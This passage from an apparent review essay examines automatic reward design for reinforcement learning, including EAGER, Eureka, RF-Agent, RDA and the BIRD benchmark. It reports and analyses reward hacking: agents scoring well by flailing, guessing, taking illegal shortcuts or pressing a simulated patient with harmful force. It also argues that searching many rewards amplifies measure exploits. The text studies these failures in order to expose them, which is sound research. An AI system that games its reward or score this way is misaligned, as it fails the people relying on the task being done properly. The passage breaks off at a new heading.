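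Their list of human contributions also leaves out several choices about the training data. The solver's demonstrations were so tidy that a model trained on them failed to recognise the attempts of a beginner. The researchers therefore made the solver take random actions in 55% of the demonstrations, with a probability of 10%, 40% or 80% per step, and kept only the attempts that still succeeded. They also wrote a formula for how many of the mismatched "no answer" questions to keep:

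P(keep) = 0.325 / (1 + exp(6.75 − 3n)) + 0.095

Here n is the number of words the two instructions share. The program keeps about 10% of the questions when the instructions share one word and 39% when they share three, because mismatches between similar instructions are harder to spot. The researchers chose the constants by experiment, so that "no answer" would appear about as often as the other answers.

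They list the reward for each objective as automatic. The model's confidence varies automatically, but the reward also depends on λ, which depends on the researchers' estimate of how long a trained agent would need for each task. The next table compares the two methods on the four decisions behind any auxiliary objective.

| Decision | ELLA | EAGER |
|---|---|---|
| What to aim for | Experts choose a family of subgoals; a classifier learns which ones matter | A rule for hiding words |
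| When it counts as reached | A classifier trained on labelled observations | A model trained on demonstrations |
| How much it is worth | Experts choose λ within a limit | The model's confidence times λ, which depends on an estimate by the researchers |
| Whether it helped | The classifier keeps subgoals that successful attempts share | The researchers compare trained agents |

ELLA automates the last decision more than EAGER does. It stops rewarding subgoals that successful attempts don't share, whereas EAGER keeps using the same kinds of question whether or not they help.

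### No engineer for what?

The evidence supports the claim that EAGER needs no engineer if this means only that nobody has to design intermediate goals for each instruction. The same rule turns any of more than a million instructions into questions, and the model's accuracy fell only modestly on unfamiliar ones. ELLA also meets this standard, since an expert chooses one family of subgoals for a whole class of instructions.

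No experiment tested the stronger claim that EAGER needs no engineer when it moves to a new environment, though one result gives it some support. Carta and colleagues used a single question-answering model for all four tasks and trained it without locked doors, yet EAGER still did well at unlocking them. But the training did include unlocked doors, in the same grid world with the same colours and objects. An environment with different objects and actions would need new demonstrations, a new estimate of N and possibly a new rule for choosing words. Carta and colleagues name the need for existing demonstrations as a limitation to remove in future work.

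EAGER does need some human work, by the paper's own account. The abstract claims only that no engineer is needed to design the auxiliary objectives, which is defensible if it refers to individual goals. Elsewhere, the paper goes too far in describing the agent as guiding its own learning "without requiring any expert intervention".

### Does training on successes prevent reward hacking?

Carta and colleagues also state that pre-training the question-answering model on successful attempts "prevents reward hacking". They argue that if an agent completes the auxiliary objectives in a meaningless way, the model will output "no answer" and the agent will earn nothing.

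The model's training data contains no failed attempts, which is a problem. Even the mismatched questions use attempts that succeeded at some other instruction, and the solver's noisy attempts were included only if they succeeded. *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a reward model trained only on successes may give high rewards to failures, which are most of what a beginner produces. *ReWiND* addresses this by playing part of each demonstration backwards. If a robot reaches for a cup and grasps it, and the last few frames then run in reverse, the robot appears to drop the cup, and the reward model learns that progress has gone down.

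ReWiND's reward model ranked videos of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts more accurately when its training data included reversed footage. The correlation between its ranking and the correct one was 0.82 with the reversed footage and 0.56 without it. ReWiND's reward model differs from EAGER's, but the result casts doubt on whether a model can learn to recognise failure from successes alone.

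EAGER's own results raise similar doubts. In PutNextTo-Local, the model needed an average of 4.4 attempts to answer correctly for the first colour and 2.6 for the first object, counting from its first answer other than "no answer". Random guessing would take about six attempts with six colours and about three with the three kinds of object that the agent can carry, so the early answers were not much better than guesses. The agent is not penalised for a wrong answer and the question stays open, so a lucky guess a few steps later still earns a reward.

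The researchers checked for guessing by inspecting a hundred attempts in which the instruction or the room gave away the answer, and found none in which the model guessed it at the very start. This evidence is useful but covers only the start of an attempt, and finding no cases in a hundred is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

The experiment without the deduction is the best evidence against the claim. The bonus led the agent towards a worse policy even though the question-answering model had learned from successes, so that training was not enough to prevent reward hacking. The protection in EAGER comes mainly from deducting the bonus after a success, and it depends on the size of λ.

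Without such protection, a faulty judge can prevent the agent from learning its task. In an experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged whether a robot had completed its task, and its judgments were the only reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task, because the model often reported success too early. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that for agents that follow instructions, rewards for the wrong behaviour are more common than missed rewards for the right behaviour, and may do more harm. One plausible reason is that a missed reward only slows learning, while a mistaken one teaches the agent to repeat the mistake. EAGER keeps the task reward, so a mistaken answer should do less damage.

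### Later methods and the need for demonstrations

Some methods from 2025 and 2026 have removed the demonstrations that EAGER needs, mostly by relying on large models that other people had already trained. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* comes closest to what Carta and colleagues wanted. Its method, VLM-PBRS, starts from a sentence that describes the goal. The agent explores for a while, and the program then shows a vision-language model pairs of images from its attempts and asks which is closer to the goal. From the answers, a second network learns a score r for each image, such that the probability of preferring image i to image j is

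P(i over j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j))

If image i has a score of 1 and image j a score of 0, the probability is 0.73. The program turns each score into a potential by squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1 and multiplying the result by 0.9. The two images have potentials of 0.66 and 0.45, so moving from j to i earns about 0.2 before discounting, and moving back loses about the same.

The models were small, and their preferences were often wrong. On seven simulated robot tasks, with five runs each, between 48% and 75% of the preferences were correct, while always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. On the tabletop tasks, one of the two models chose the second image in at least 80% of its answers, regardless of the order of the images. Learning was still faster than with the sparse reward alone, though only slightly on the two tasks where accuracy was no better than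 chance. The potential-based form made these unreliable preferences usable. When the researchers instead added a reward model learned from such preferences directly to the task reward, it interfered with learning on three of the five tasks in their main comparison.

People still did some work on individual tasks. They expanded one goal description because the light switch was in an unusual place above the stove, and corrected another to specify the top left burner. They removed coloured markers from the images because the markers might have distracted the model, extended the prompt for the kitchen tasks and set the factor of 0.9. This is far less work than collecting thousands of demonstrations, but someone who knew the kitchen had to notice that the light switch needed explaining. The method also needs a task reward that signals when the robot has succeeded.

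*TOPReward* (2026) is closer to EAGER's use of confidence. A vision-language model receives a video of the robot and a statement that the video shows the robot completing its instruction. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the word "True", so it rises from −0.69 at a probability of 0.5 to −0.11 at 0.9. This method does not require training a question-answering model on demonstrations first. But when the robot has no other reward, it can score well by doing anything the model mistakes for success. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which uses reasoning about video as a robot's only reward, includes attempts by non-experts in its reward model's training data and compares the model's susceptibility to reward hacking with that of other models.

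Other methods still rely on demonstrations of different tasks. ReWiND needs none for a new task, but its reward model first learns from about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 other tasks in the same setting, along with some 356,000 recordings from a public robotics collection. On eight new simulated tasks, it reached a success rate of 79%, about twice that of the best competing method. An hour of practice raised the average success rate of a real two-armed robot on five tasks from 12% to 68%. Without the demonstrations from the robot's own setting, the correlation in the ranking test fell from 0.82 to 0.18. In the real-world tests, a person also had to reset the scene after each attempt and tell the system when the robot had succeeded.

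*From Demonstrations to Rewards* showed that a vision-language model with a generic prompt could be exploited, then used demonstrations to improve the prompt. *Reward-Zero* (2026) derives a measure of progress from the wording of the instruction, but it lists verification against reward hacking as an open problem for language-based rewards and notes that recent proposals bring people back to refine these rewards.

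Language can also guide an agent without changing the reward. Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, also worked with BabyAI. They had a language model suggest actions and added the suggestions to the agent's observations, so the agent could learn when to follow them and when to ignore them. In the hardest of three environments, this raised the final success rate by 71% relative to an agent without suggestions. Bad suggestions can still waste the agent's time, but they can't make the wrong behaviour more rewarding, because the agent gets no reward for following them.

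## Reward functions written by language models

Most of the methods in the previous section add something to the task reward. A language model can instead write an entire reward function as code, which replaces the task reward during training. Most research on automatic reward design now takes this approach, and it has produced the best-known claims that machines write better rewards than engineers.

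### One round of the loop

The button-pressing example in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* is a run of Eureka, a method from 2023, on a task from Meta-World, a set of manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. One round went as follows:

1. The language model wrote eight reward functions in Python, and a program checked that they ran.
2. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained a separate policy on each function for a million steps.
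3. The program measured how often each policy pressed the button. Success ranged from 89% with the best reward, A, to 0% with the worst, H.
4. The program kept A and showed the model how its separate terms, such as those for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model used this record to write a revised version, A′.

The generated reward replaced Meta-World's own reward during training, so the policy trained on H spent a million steps learning to score higher on H, and nothing in its training could correct H.

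Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, print an example of a revision. A robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation. Let q be the remaining error in the object's rotation, d the distance from the nearest fingertip to the object, and P a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The model's first draft and its later version were

R_draft = exp(−20q) + d

R_revised = 0.5 exp(−30q) + 0.3 exp(−10d) − 0.2P

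The draft, as printed, mistakenly adds the distance itself, so the reward is higher when the fingertips are 0.3 units from the object than when they are 0.1 units away. In the revised version, the distance term falls from exp(−1), or 0.37, at 0.1 units to 0.05 at 0.3 units. The loop can therefore correct an error that no person has pointed out, as long as the better reward also leads to a better score.

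Ma and colleagues give the model a record of each reward term because a success rate alone doesn't show what went wrong. If the arm never presses the button and its reward for reaching stays near zero, the model should probably work on the reaching term first. They ask for 16 functions at a time, partly to guard against faulty code. If half of all functions failed to run, for example, the chance that all 16 would fail would be one in 65,536.

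### Eureka against the experts

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, using GPT-4 to write the rewards. Nine tasks, including running and flying, came with the simulator Isaac Gym. The other 20 came from a benchmark in which two robot hands must work together. They compared Eureka's rewards with the dense rewards supplied with the tasks, which were written by the reinforcement learning researchers who designed the tasks.

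According to the abstract, Eureka outperforms human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the results section, however, Eureka "matches or exceeds" the human rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. That makes 24 of 29, or 83%, so the figure in the abstract apparently includes ties.

For the Isaac Gym tasks, whose scores have different units, the researchers normalised each result:

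normalised score = (method − sparse) / |human − sparse|

Here "sparse" is the score of a policy trained directly on the benchmark's measure of success. If that policy scores 2, a policy trained on the human reward scores 6, and one trained on the generated reward scores 8, the normalised score is (8 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 1.5. A human reward always has a normalised score of 1 if it beats the sparse one.

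The comparison favoured the human rewards in that the benchmarks' makers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to work well with them. But it also favoured Eureka, which could try up to 400 rewards per task (five searches of five rounds, with 16 candidates per round). The human side had one reward per task, and nobody revised it after seeing the scores. Ma and colleagues trained five policies on each final reward, which reduces the effect of a lucky run, but they compared the rewards on the same measure that had guided Eureka's search.

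Eureka automates the writing of reward functions but evaluates the results with a measure that people wrote. For the two-handed tasks, this measure records whether the robot succeeded, and for the others it depends on the task. Eureka can also start from a human-written reward or take a person's comments on the trained policy's behaviour.

### A better search with the same measure

Eureka revises only the best candidate of each round, so ideas in weaker candidates are easily lost. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward in a tree, where each branch records a series of revisions. It chooses which reward to develop next by weighing the reward's score against how often the search has tried that part of the tree. The language model then changes the reward's terms or weights, combines it with a successful reward from elsewhere, reviews the revisions that led to it, or writes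 a deliberately different one.

The table gives their results on seven Isaac Gym tasks. GPT-4o wrote the rewards, up to 80 per search. Higher scores are better. REvolve (Hazra and colleagues, 2025) normally uses human preferences to choose between rewards, but Gao and colleagues ran an automatic version that uses the benchmark's score instead.

| Task | Human reward | Eureka | REvolve, automatic | RF-Agent |
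|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.75 | 5.77 | 5.90 | 7.10 |
| Anymal | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Humanoid | 5.89 | 5.44 | 4.87 | 6.37 |
| Quadcopter | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| AllegroHand | 11.41 | 22.55 | 23.11 | 24.04 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| ShadowHand | 8.56 | 12.27 | 9.02 | 14.09 |

RF-Agent did better than the human rewards on every task. Eureka and REvolve did worse on Ant and Humanoid, where the robot has to run.

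The average normalised scores are 2.68 for RF-Agent, 2.03 for REvolve and 2.00 for Eureka, but one task, FrankaCabinet, raises all three considerably. In this task, a robot arm has to open a cabinet, and the human reward scored 0.11 and the sparse reward 0.04. Normalising divides by the gap of only 0.07, which gives RF-Agent a score of 10.7. Without FrankaCabinet, the averages fall to 1.34, 1.11 and 1.19, so the generated rewards still beat the human ones, but by much less.

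The choice of language model mattered too. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, Eureka's average fell to 0.63, below the human rewards, while RF-Agent's was 1.70. (The printed average for REvolve with this model is 0.67, but its scores on the individual tasks give about 1.06.)

Gao and colleagues also tested ten of the two-handed tasks, with GPT-4o mini and up to 512 rewards per search, and grouped them by how well the human rewards worked. Where the human rewards worked well, RF-Agent matched them or did slightly better, while Eureka and REvolve did less than half as well on three tasks, including stacking blocks. All three automatic methods did well on the tasks where the human rewards worked poorly. This suggests that a large advantage over the "human expert" may depend on how weak the expert's reward was.

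*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different remedy for lost ideas. It keeps a pool of separate reward terms and returns to the previous pool when no new candidate comes close to the best score so far. On 17 tasks from the same two benchmarks, its reported results were 25.2% better than those of earlier language-model methods in locomotion and 6.6% better in manipulation.

### Choosing rewards without the benchmark's score

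Many tasks outside benchmarks have no measure of success yet. In the original version of REvolve, people instead watch pairs of videos of trained policies and choose the better one, and the program turns their choices into ratings like those of chess players. The language model also receives their written criticisms. This suits tasks such as driving, where people may recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it, but it requires people to judge policies throughout the search. The results in the table above come from the automatic version, so they don't show how well human preferences work as a selection measure.

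Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, replace the human viewer with a vision-language model. Their method, RDA, first divides the instruction into subtasks. The model then uses videos of each trained policy to rate every subtask from 0 to 1 and explain the ratings. RDA keeps the reward function with the highest average rating and uses the explanations to revise the code and the list of subtasks.

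In one example, a humanoid robot had to push a box to a target with both hands, but it leaned on the box with its torso. The judge scored the subtask of placing both hands on the box at only 0.5. The revised code multiplies the reward for moving the box forward by the smaller of two contact values, one for each hand. If the left hand scores 0.9 and the right hand 0.1, the robot receives a tenth of the reward for pushing, whereas averaging the two values would have given it half.

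Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka and with the benchmarks' own dense rewards, using three runs per task. They measured success with the benchmark's test, and alignment by having another model rate how well videos of the policy matched the instruction.

| Reward | Tabletop tasks: success | Tabletop tasks: alignment | Humanoid tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
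| Human, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | Slightly above RDA | 0.47 |
| RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

On the 12 tabletop tasks, Eureka and RDA performed about equally well, and both did better than the human rewards. On the four humanoid tasks, Eureka often succeeded in the wrong way, for example by throwing the package to the target instead of pushing it. Its selection measure recorded only success, so it could not distinguish the two, while RDA's judge could. RDA's advantage in alignment may be somewhat inflated, however, because GPT-5 chose the rewards and GPT-4.1 rated the final policies, and two models from the same company may share preferences or overlook the same faults.

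Visual feedback seems to have helped the most. In a test on two tasks, adding it to a version of Eureka that reused earlier policies raised success from 0.55 to 0.83 and alignment from 0.35 to 0.82. Dividing the instruction into subtasks then raised success to 1.0.

### Measures derived from a description

Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, go further and have a language model write both the reward functions and the measure used to choose between them. Their method, LEARN-Opt, gives the model a written description of the system and an objective such as "Open the cabinet door". The model writes code that measures success from recorded data. It does this three times, and LEARN-Opt chooses which reward to keep by a vote across the three programs.

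The researchers used a small language model to run ten complete searches for each of five tasks. They then trained policies on each search's final reward with four new random seeds, which change the chance events in training. The table compares the average and the best of the ten searches with the IsaacLab simulator's default rewards.

| Task and measure | Default reward | LEARN-Opt, average | LEARN-Opt, best | Eureka, average | Eureka, best |
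|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, error (lower is better) | 0.0048 | 0.0056 | 0.0034 | 0.0050 | 0.0045 |
| Quadcopter, distance (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ant, speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 | 5.55 | 7.82 |
| Humanoid, speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 | 3.99 | 5.90 |
| Cabinet, share of time open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

On average, both methods did worse than the default reward on all five tasks. The best of ten searches with each method beat the default on four tasks, although some differences were small compared with the variation between training runs. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that the average candidate fails and that users need several searches to find a good one. Almost all the other language models they tried also did worse than the default on average.

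Someone who runs ten searches must then decide which result is best. LEARN-Opt used no human-written measures within each search, but the researchers picked the best result using measures they had written themselves, so the figures in the "best" columns depend on those measures. A user without such measures would have to rely on the program's own votes or compare the policies by eye.

Supplying the human-written measures during the search helped on some tasks. The average speed in Ant rose from 5.30 to 7.01, almost the default level, and the average distance in Quadcopter fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The cabinet and Humanoid results barely changed, and the Cartpole error increased. A model-written measure can be a workable substitute, but a good human measure is worth using when one exists.

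### Six methods with the same resources

These papers use different language models, learning algorithms and numbers of candidates, so their results are hard to compare. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs the methods in one program. The researchers compared Eureka, RF-Agent, REvolve and RDA, as well as R* and CARD, on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. Each search had five rounds of eight candidates, except CARD's, which trained only four policies in total.

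REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA beat it on the fourth, which involved humanoid robots. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest. CARD used about a tenth of the training steps and did worse, but by less than the researchers had expected. REvolve again used an automatic score in place of human preferences, so its success probably comes from keeping a varied population of reward functions.

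The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices by adding each one to Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. Only four clearly helped:

- judging each policy at the point in training when it earned the most from its generated reward
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model
- using task success as the selection measure
- showing the model the last four turns of the conversation

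With 30 choices and the researchers' 95% confidence intervals, we would expect chance alone to produce fewer than one clear benefit. The four choices that showed one did not include two central features of Eureka, the environment's source code and the separate feedback on each reward term. These features may still be useful, since the tests covered nine tasks and a recent language model may need less help than GPT-4 did in 2023.

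The researchers then searched for a better combination of choices by starting from RDA and trying 24 configurations on four tasks. The result was ERA-U, which still relies on a vision-language judge. ERA-S is identical except that it chooses rewards by the benchmark's reference reward. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second across the 21 tasks, with or without the tasks used for development. The ranking is based on how often one method beats another on the same task, by any margin. ERA-S was clearly better than REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly better than RDA.

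More rounds of revision often helped little, probably because the later ones mostly adjusted weights. When Eureka was limited to 16 candidate reward functions, it did about equally well on seven of ten Meta-World tasks whether it wrote all 16 at once or spread them over several rounds of revision. On the other three, writing them all at once did worst, so feedback seems to matter mainly on harder tasks.

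Revising the generated rewards also did not bring them closer to the human ones. The researchers measured this with EPIC, a distance that ignores potential-based shaping and is 0 when two rewards favour the same policies. On Meta-World, most methods' rewards were about 0.2 from the reference reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards, and the distance rose slightly over five rounds. The distance had almost no correlation with the benchmark score, so a generated reward evidently doesn't have to resemble the engineer's to train a good policy.

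### How strong were the human rewards?

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* states in its introduction that generated rewards "typically far surpass human-written ones", but its closing discussion claims only that a search can produce rewards that outperform human-written ones. The paper's main comparison can't test either claim because it includes no policies trained on the human-written rewards.

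The evidence from the other papers is mixed. Eureka's headline result includes ties. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Eureka lost to human rewards on two running tasks and lost badly on three two-handed ones. The average search by Cardenoso and Caarls did worse than the default on every task. RF-Agent's wins on all seven Isaac Gym tasks support the remark, as do the large advantages Lee and colleagues found for both automatic methods on the humanoid tasks. But the human rewards led to success in only 8% of attempts at the humanoid tasks, so they were not hard to beat.

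None of these comparisons gave an engineer the same opportunity to revise. The generated reward was the best of dozens or hundreds, while the human reward was the one that came with the benchmark. Its makers may have stopped improving it once an agent could learn the task. The search also selects the generated reward using the same algorithm as the test, which gives that reward an advantage because, as Booth and colleagues found, the best reward depends heavily on the algorithm. Ma and colleagues' comparison is stronger in this respect because they used settings tuned for the human rewards.

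Human-written rewards may also include aims that the score ignores. For several walking and running tasks in BIRD, the reference reward penalizes effort, but the benchmark score counts only how far the robot travels. A policy that moves efficiently may then score lower than one that goes a little farther with violent movements. In a small set of human ratings, BIRD found policies that scored well but moved unnaturally.

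The results suggest that, with enough attempts and a suitable selection measure, a language model can often write a reward function that matches or beats the one supplied with a benchmark. No one has tested whether it would beat an engineer who could train with 40 or 400 reward functions and compare the results.

### The work that remains

An engineer using one of these methods no longer has to choose reward terms, write their formulas, adjust their weights or start again after each failed run. The table shows what people still supply and how many policies each method trains.

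| Method | Selection measure | What people supply for a task | Policies trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Benchmark's score | Task description, readable source code, measure of success | Up to 80 per search, with five searches |
| RF-Agent | Benchmark's score | The same | Up to 80 or 512 |
| REvolve, original | Human preferences | Task description, choices between videos, comments | Up to 112 |
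| RDA | Vision-language model's ratings | Detailed instruction, simulator | 20 or 40 |
| LEARN-Opt | Measures written by the model | Objective, list of the system's variables and actions | About 40 per search, with ten searches |

Even a short task description can take considerable work to write. HumanoidBench had no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them from the official task definitions. The instruction for the package task was to stand behind the package, maintain contact and push. Without the mention of contact, RDA's judge would have had less basis for rejecting a throw. Cardenoso and Caarls adapted their system descriptions from existing documentation and the simulator's source code, although LEARN-Opt itself does not receive that code.

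The program also needs access to the right quantities. A reward for opening a cabinet is hard to write if the code doesn't show which variable holds the door's position. Cardenoso and Caarls attribute Eureka's poor results on their cabinet task to this kind of gap between the objective and the source code. Ma and colleagues wrote a script that extracts the relevant parts of the code automatically, but it works only if the simulator makes those parts available.

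The measure of success may be the hardest part to supply for a new task. Benchmarks include one, and an engineer could write one in a few lines for a robot that has to put a ball beside a box. For a car, the measure would have to weigh arrival against crashes, comfort and delay, and experts have badly misjudged such trade-offs in published driving rewards. Writing a good measure means settling many of the difficult questions, though the measure may still be too sparse to use for training. In much of the BIRD comparison, the score used to choose between generated rewards was the return from a hand-written dense reward, so the engineer's reward was used to evaluate the agent instead of to train it.

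The search takes a lot of computation because each candidate that passes the checks normally requires training a new policy. In BIRD, a search used roughly 7 GPU hours on average for tasks where a robot arm assists a person, and about 24 hours for the humanoid tasks. Over about 1,500 runs, the language models processed 2.2 billion tokens (pieces of text), or about 1.5 million per run.

Trying fewer candidate rewards saves computation but can lower success. When Lee and colleagues reduced the number of candidates per round from eight to one, RDA's average success on two tasks fell from 1.0 to 0.20. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their better search still requires repeated training. CARD screens rewards before training by checking whether they rank recorded successes above failures, but a simpler check may reject nothing. While developing ERA-U, the BIRD researchers tested whether each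 reward favoured an expert over random behaviour, and all of about 600 candidates passed.

The amount of training is also why the experiments take place in simulators. Training 40 policies for a million steps each takes 40 million steps. A single physical robot taking 20 steps per second would need about 23 days of uninterrupted movement, not counting breakages or the time to reset the scene. For a task with no simulator, someone would have to build one first.

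These methods may therefore save engineers time, especially when a simulator and a measure of success already exist. But the papers' main results are scores, success rates and numbers of policies, which don't measure hours of human work. A direct test would give engineers and a reward-writing program the same new tasks and number of training runs. It would record all the time people spent, including time spent correcting a misleading description or working out why a high-scoring policy was unacceptable.

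## What goes wrong when nobody checks, and what checking adds

A program that writes dozens or hundreds of reward functions and keeps the best is only as sound as the selection measure that defines "best". The argument for this has three premises:

1. The program keeps a reward function because the policy trained on it scored well, and for no other reason.
2. The measure records only part of what people want, so some unwanted behaviour scores as well as the wanted behaviour, or better.
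3. The more reward functions the program tries, the more likely it is to find one that produces such behaviour.

If all three hold, automation removes an intermediate goal's mistakes when they lower the score, keeps them when they don't affect it, and favours them when they raise it. Misspecification then comes from the measure used to choose the intermediate goal.

Suppose 5% of generated rewards teach a robot to ram the box across the room, and ramming scores higher than careful carrying because it is faster. An engineer who tries a single reward has a 5% chance of getting the ramming robot. A program that tries 40 and keeps the top scorer has an 87% chance, and one that tries 400 is almost certain to get it.

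The first premise is true by design for methods such as Eureka, in which a generated reward replaces the task reward. When the task reward stays in training, as in EAGER, a fault in it does the same damage. The second premise has to be tested for each measure. The third depends on how common the unwanted behaviour is. Selection also puts less pressure on a faulty measure than training does, because a policy trained directly on the measure has millions of steps to learn to exploit it, while a search that only selects by it has perhaps 40 chances to find an exploit.

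In a simple grid world, one measure of the result is probably easier to check than many intermediate goals. The measure can be much simpler than a training reward because it only has to evaluate the result, while the reward has to guide the agent at every step. BabyAI's verifier uses a few rules to evaluate the results of a vast number of different instructions, so checking those rules once covers every instruction.

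This reply is less convincing when people care how the agent does the task. A measure that covers force, comfort and style can become as complicated as the reward it was supposed to replace, and a fault in a shared measure affects every task that uses it. Engineers who design rewards by hand also normally watch the agent in every round, and automation removes that check unless someone deliberately restores it. The reply is a good reason to concentrate human effort on the measure, but not to leave it unchecked.

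### High scores for strange behaviour

For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of policies trained on automatically designed rewards. They rated completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and, for most clips, naturalness (whether it did so in the way they expected). They knew the purpose of the study but not which method had produced each clip. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmarks' scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

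| Tasks | Clips | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies) | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (robot arm helping a person) | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two lowest correlations have different explanations. On Assistax, human raters gave higher scores than the benchmark did. The arm seemed to be in the right place, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool was touching its target. The benchmark's score includes contact force, which the raters could not see. The correlation is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.76.

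The walking reward in the HumanoidBench benchmark multiplies terms for upright posture, a speed close to one metre per second, and low effort. None of these terms requires the robot to take steps. Of the 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward that counts as success, but human raters judged all 9 unnatural. In the published examples, the robots flail wildly.

To check whether the odd policies came from the learning algorithm or the reward, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the learned policies, so the fault was in the reference reward. Engineers had written that reward, and it could mislead a person tuning a reward by hand as easily as a program.

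A policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch also earned at least 75% of the reference reward. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of a 300-kilogram object and enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a reward for human preferences that Assistax already includes, so checking that score would have exposed the problem.

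Of the 75 clips that raters considered largely complete, 11 (15%) had very low naturalness. The study shows that automatic reward design can produce harmful behaviour with a high score, but not that it does so more often than hand-written rewards do, because it had no comparison group of policies trained on them.

The researchers predict that stronger language models will widen the gap between score and naturalness unless the objective or the feedback includes naturalness. This follows from the argument about selection measures, since a better search finds more ways to score well. However, they used the same model to write all the rewards, so their experiments don't test the prediction.

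### Racing with and without human comments

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tested what a small amount of human feedback adds. They instructed their system to win races in the video game Gran Turismo 7 while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten reward functions, a filter kept five, and the system trained an agent on each of the five. A vision-language model then compared the agents in pairs to choose the best. One of the researchers wrote comments on that agent's behaviour, which the language model used in the next round.

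The researchers also tested the system without these comments, and a simpler version that kept the comments but had only one reward per round. They counted a final agent as valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. Those five agents had trained on a reward that experts refined over a long period. The last column shows how many runs produced agents with a better average finishing place than GT Sophy.

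| Version | Human comments | Rewards trained per round | Valid agents | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | 5 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward at a time | Yes | 1 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Full system without a person | No | 5 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

If human comments made no difference, a gap as large as 10 to 3 would occur only about 0.3% of the time. The difference between 3 and 1 in the last column could easily be due to chance. The version that trained one reward per round with human comments produced more valid agents than the version that trained five without them, so human comments seem to have mattered more for valid driving than a wider search.

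Seven of the ten runs without human help produced agents that exceeded the limits on contact with other cars or time off the track. The evaluation ranked such agents last however fast they were, and Ma and colleagues consider this the most likely reason for this version's poor average result. Its rewards also tended to get worse from round to round. Yet one run produced an agent that beat GT Sophy, so the system could find an excellent reward without human help, but not reliably.

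In the runs without a person, a language model wrote the comments. It was instructed to describe the agent's behaviour objectively, without saying whether the behaviour was good or bad, so a model allowed to criticise might have narrowed the gap. The person who wrote the comments in the other runs was one of the researchers, and may have known which faults the final evaluation would penalise.

Ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents from the full system and agreed with one another 79% of the time. The vision-language model agreed with them 74% of the time, so its choices were not obviously the problem. But a comparison only shows which agent is better. If all five agents push other cars off the track, the best of them still does, and the next round starts from that agent's reward. A person can say that the driving is unacceptable and explain why.

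The researchers also had to correct their final evaluation. Earlier work on racing had measured sportsmanship by collision time, but some agents gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, so the researchers added a limit on time off the track.

### Reading the reward code

The easiest check is to read the reward function before training. An expert can spot a wrong sign, a missing term or a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly. They can also work out by hand, as Knox and colleagues did, whether the function scores a crash higher than staying parked. In the Gran Turismo runs, 55% of 200 generated rewards encouraged the car to stay near the centre of the track. Anyone who knows racing would question this, because the fastest line usually cuts across the track in corners.

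Reading a reward is less useful for judging its weights. All 200 rewards included terms for progress, collisions and staying on the track, so every one would have passed a check for those terms. Ma and colleagues found that they could make nearly any generated reward, including poor ones, closely match a successful one by adjusting its weights, so much of the difference between good and bad rewards was in the weights.

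Even experienced people struggle with those numbers. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) showed 11 reinforcement learning practitioners pairs of reward functions for Booth and colleagues' food and water task, and asked which reward in each pair would train the better agent. The practitioners also had a ranking of 12 recorded attempts, with videos. With no other help, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than a coin toss. Three made no mistakes, so some experts can do this well, but each reward consisted of only a few numbers and the world had only 16 cells.

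### Watching what the agent does

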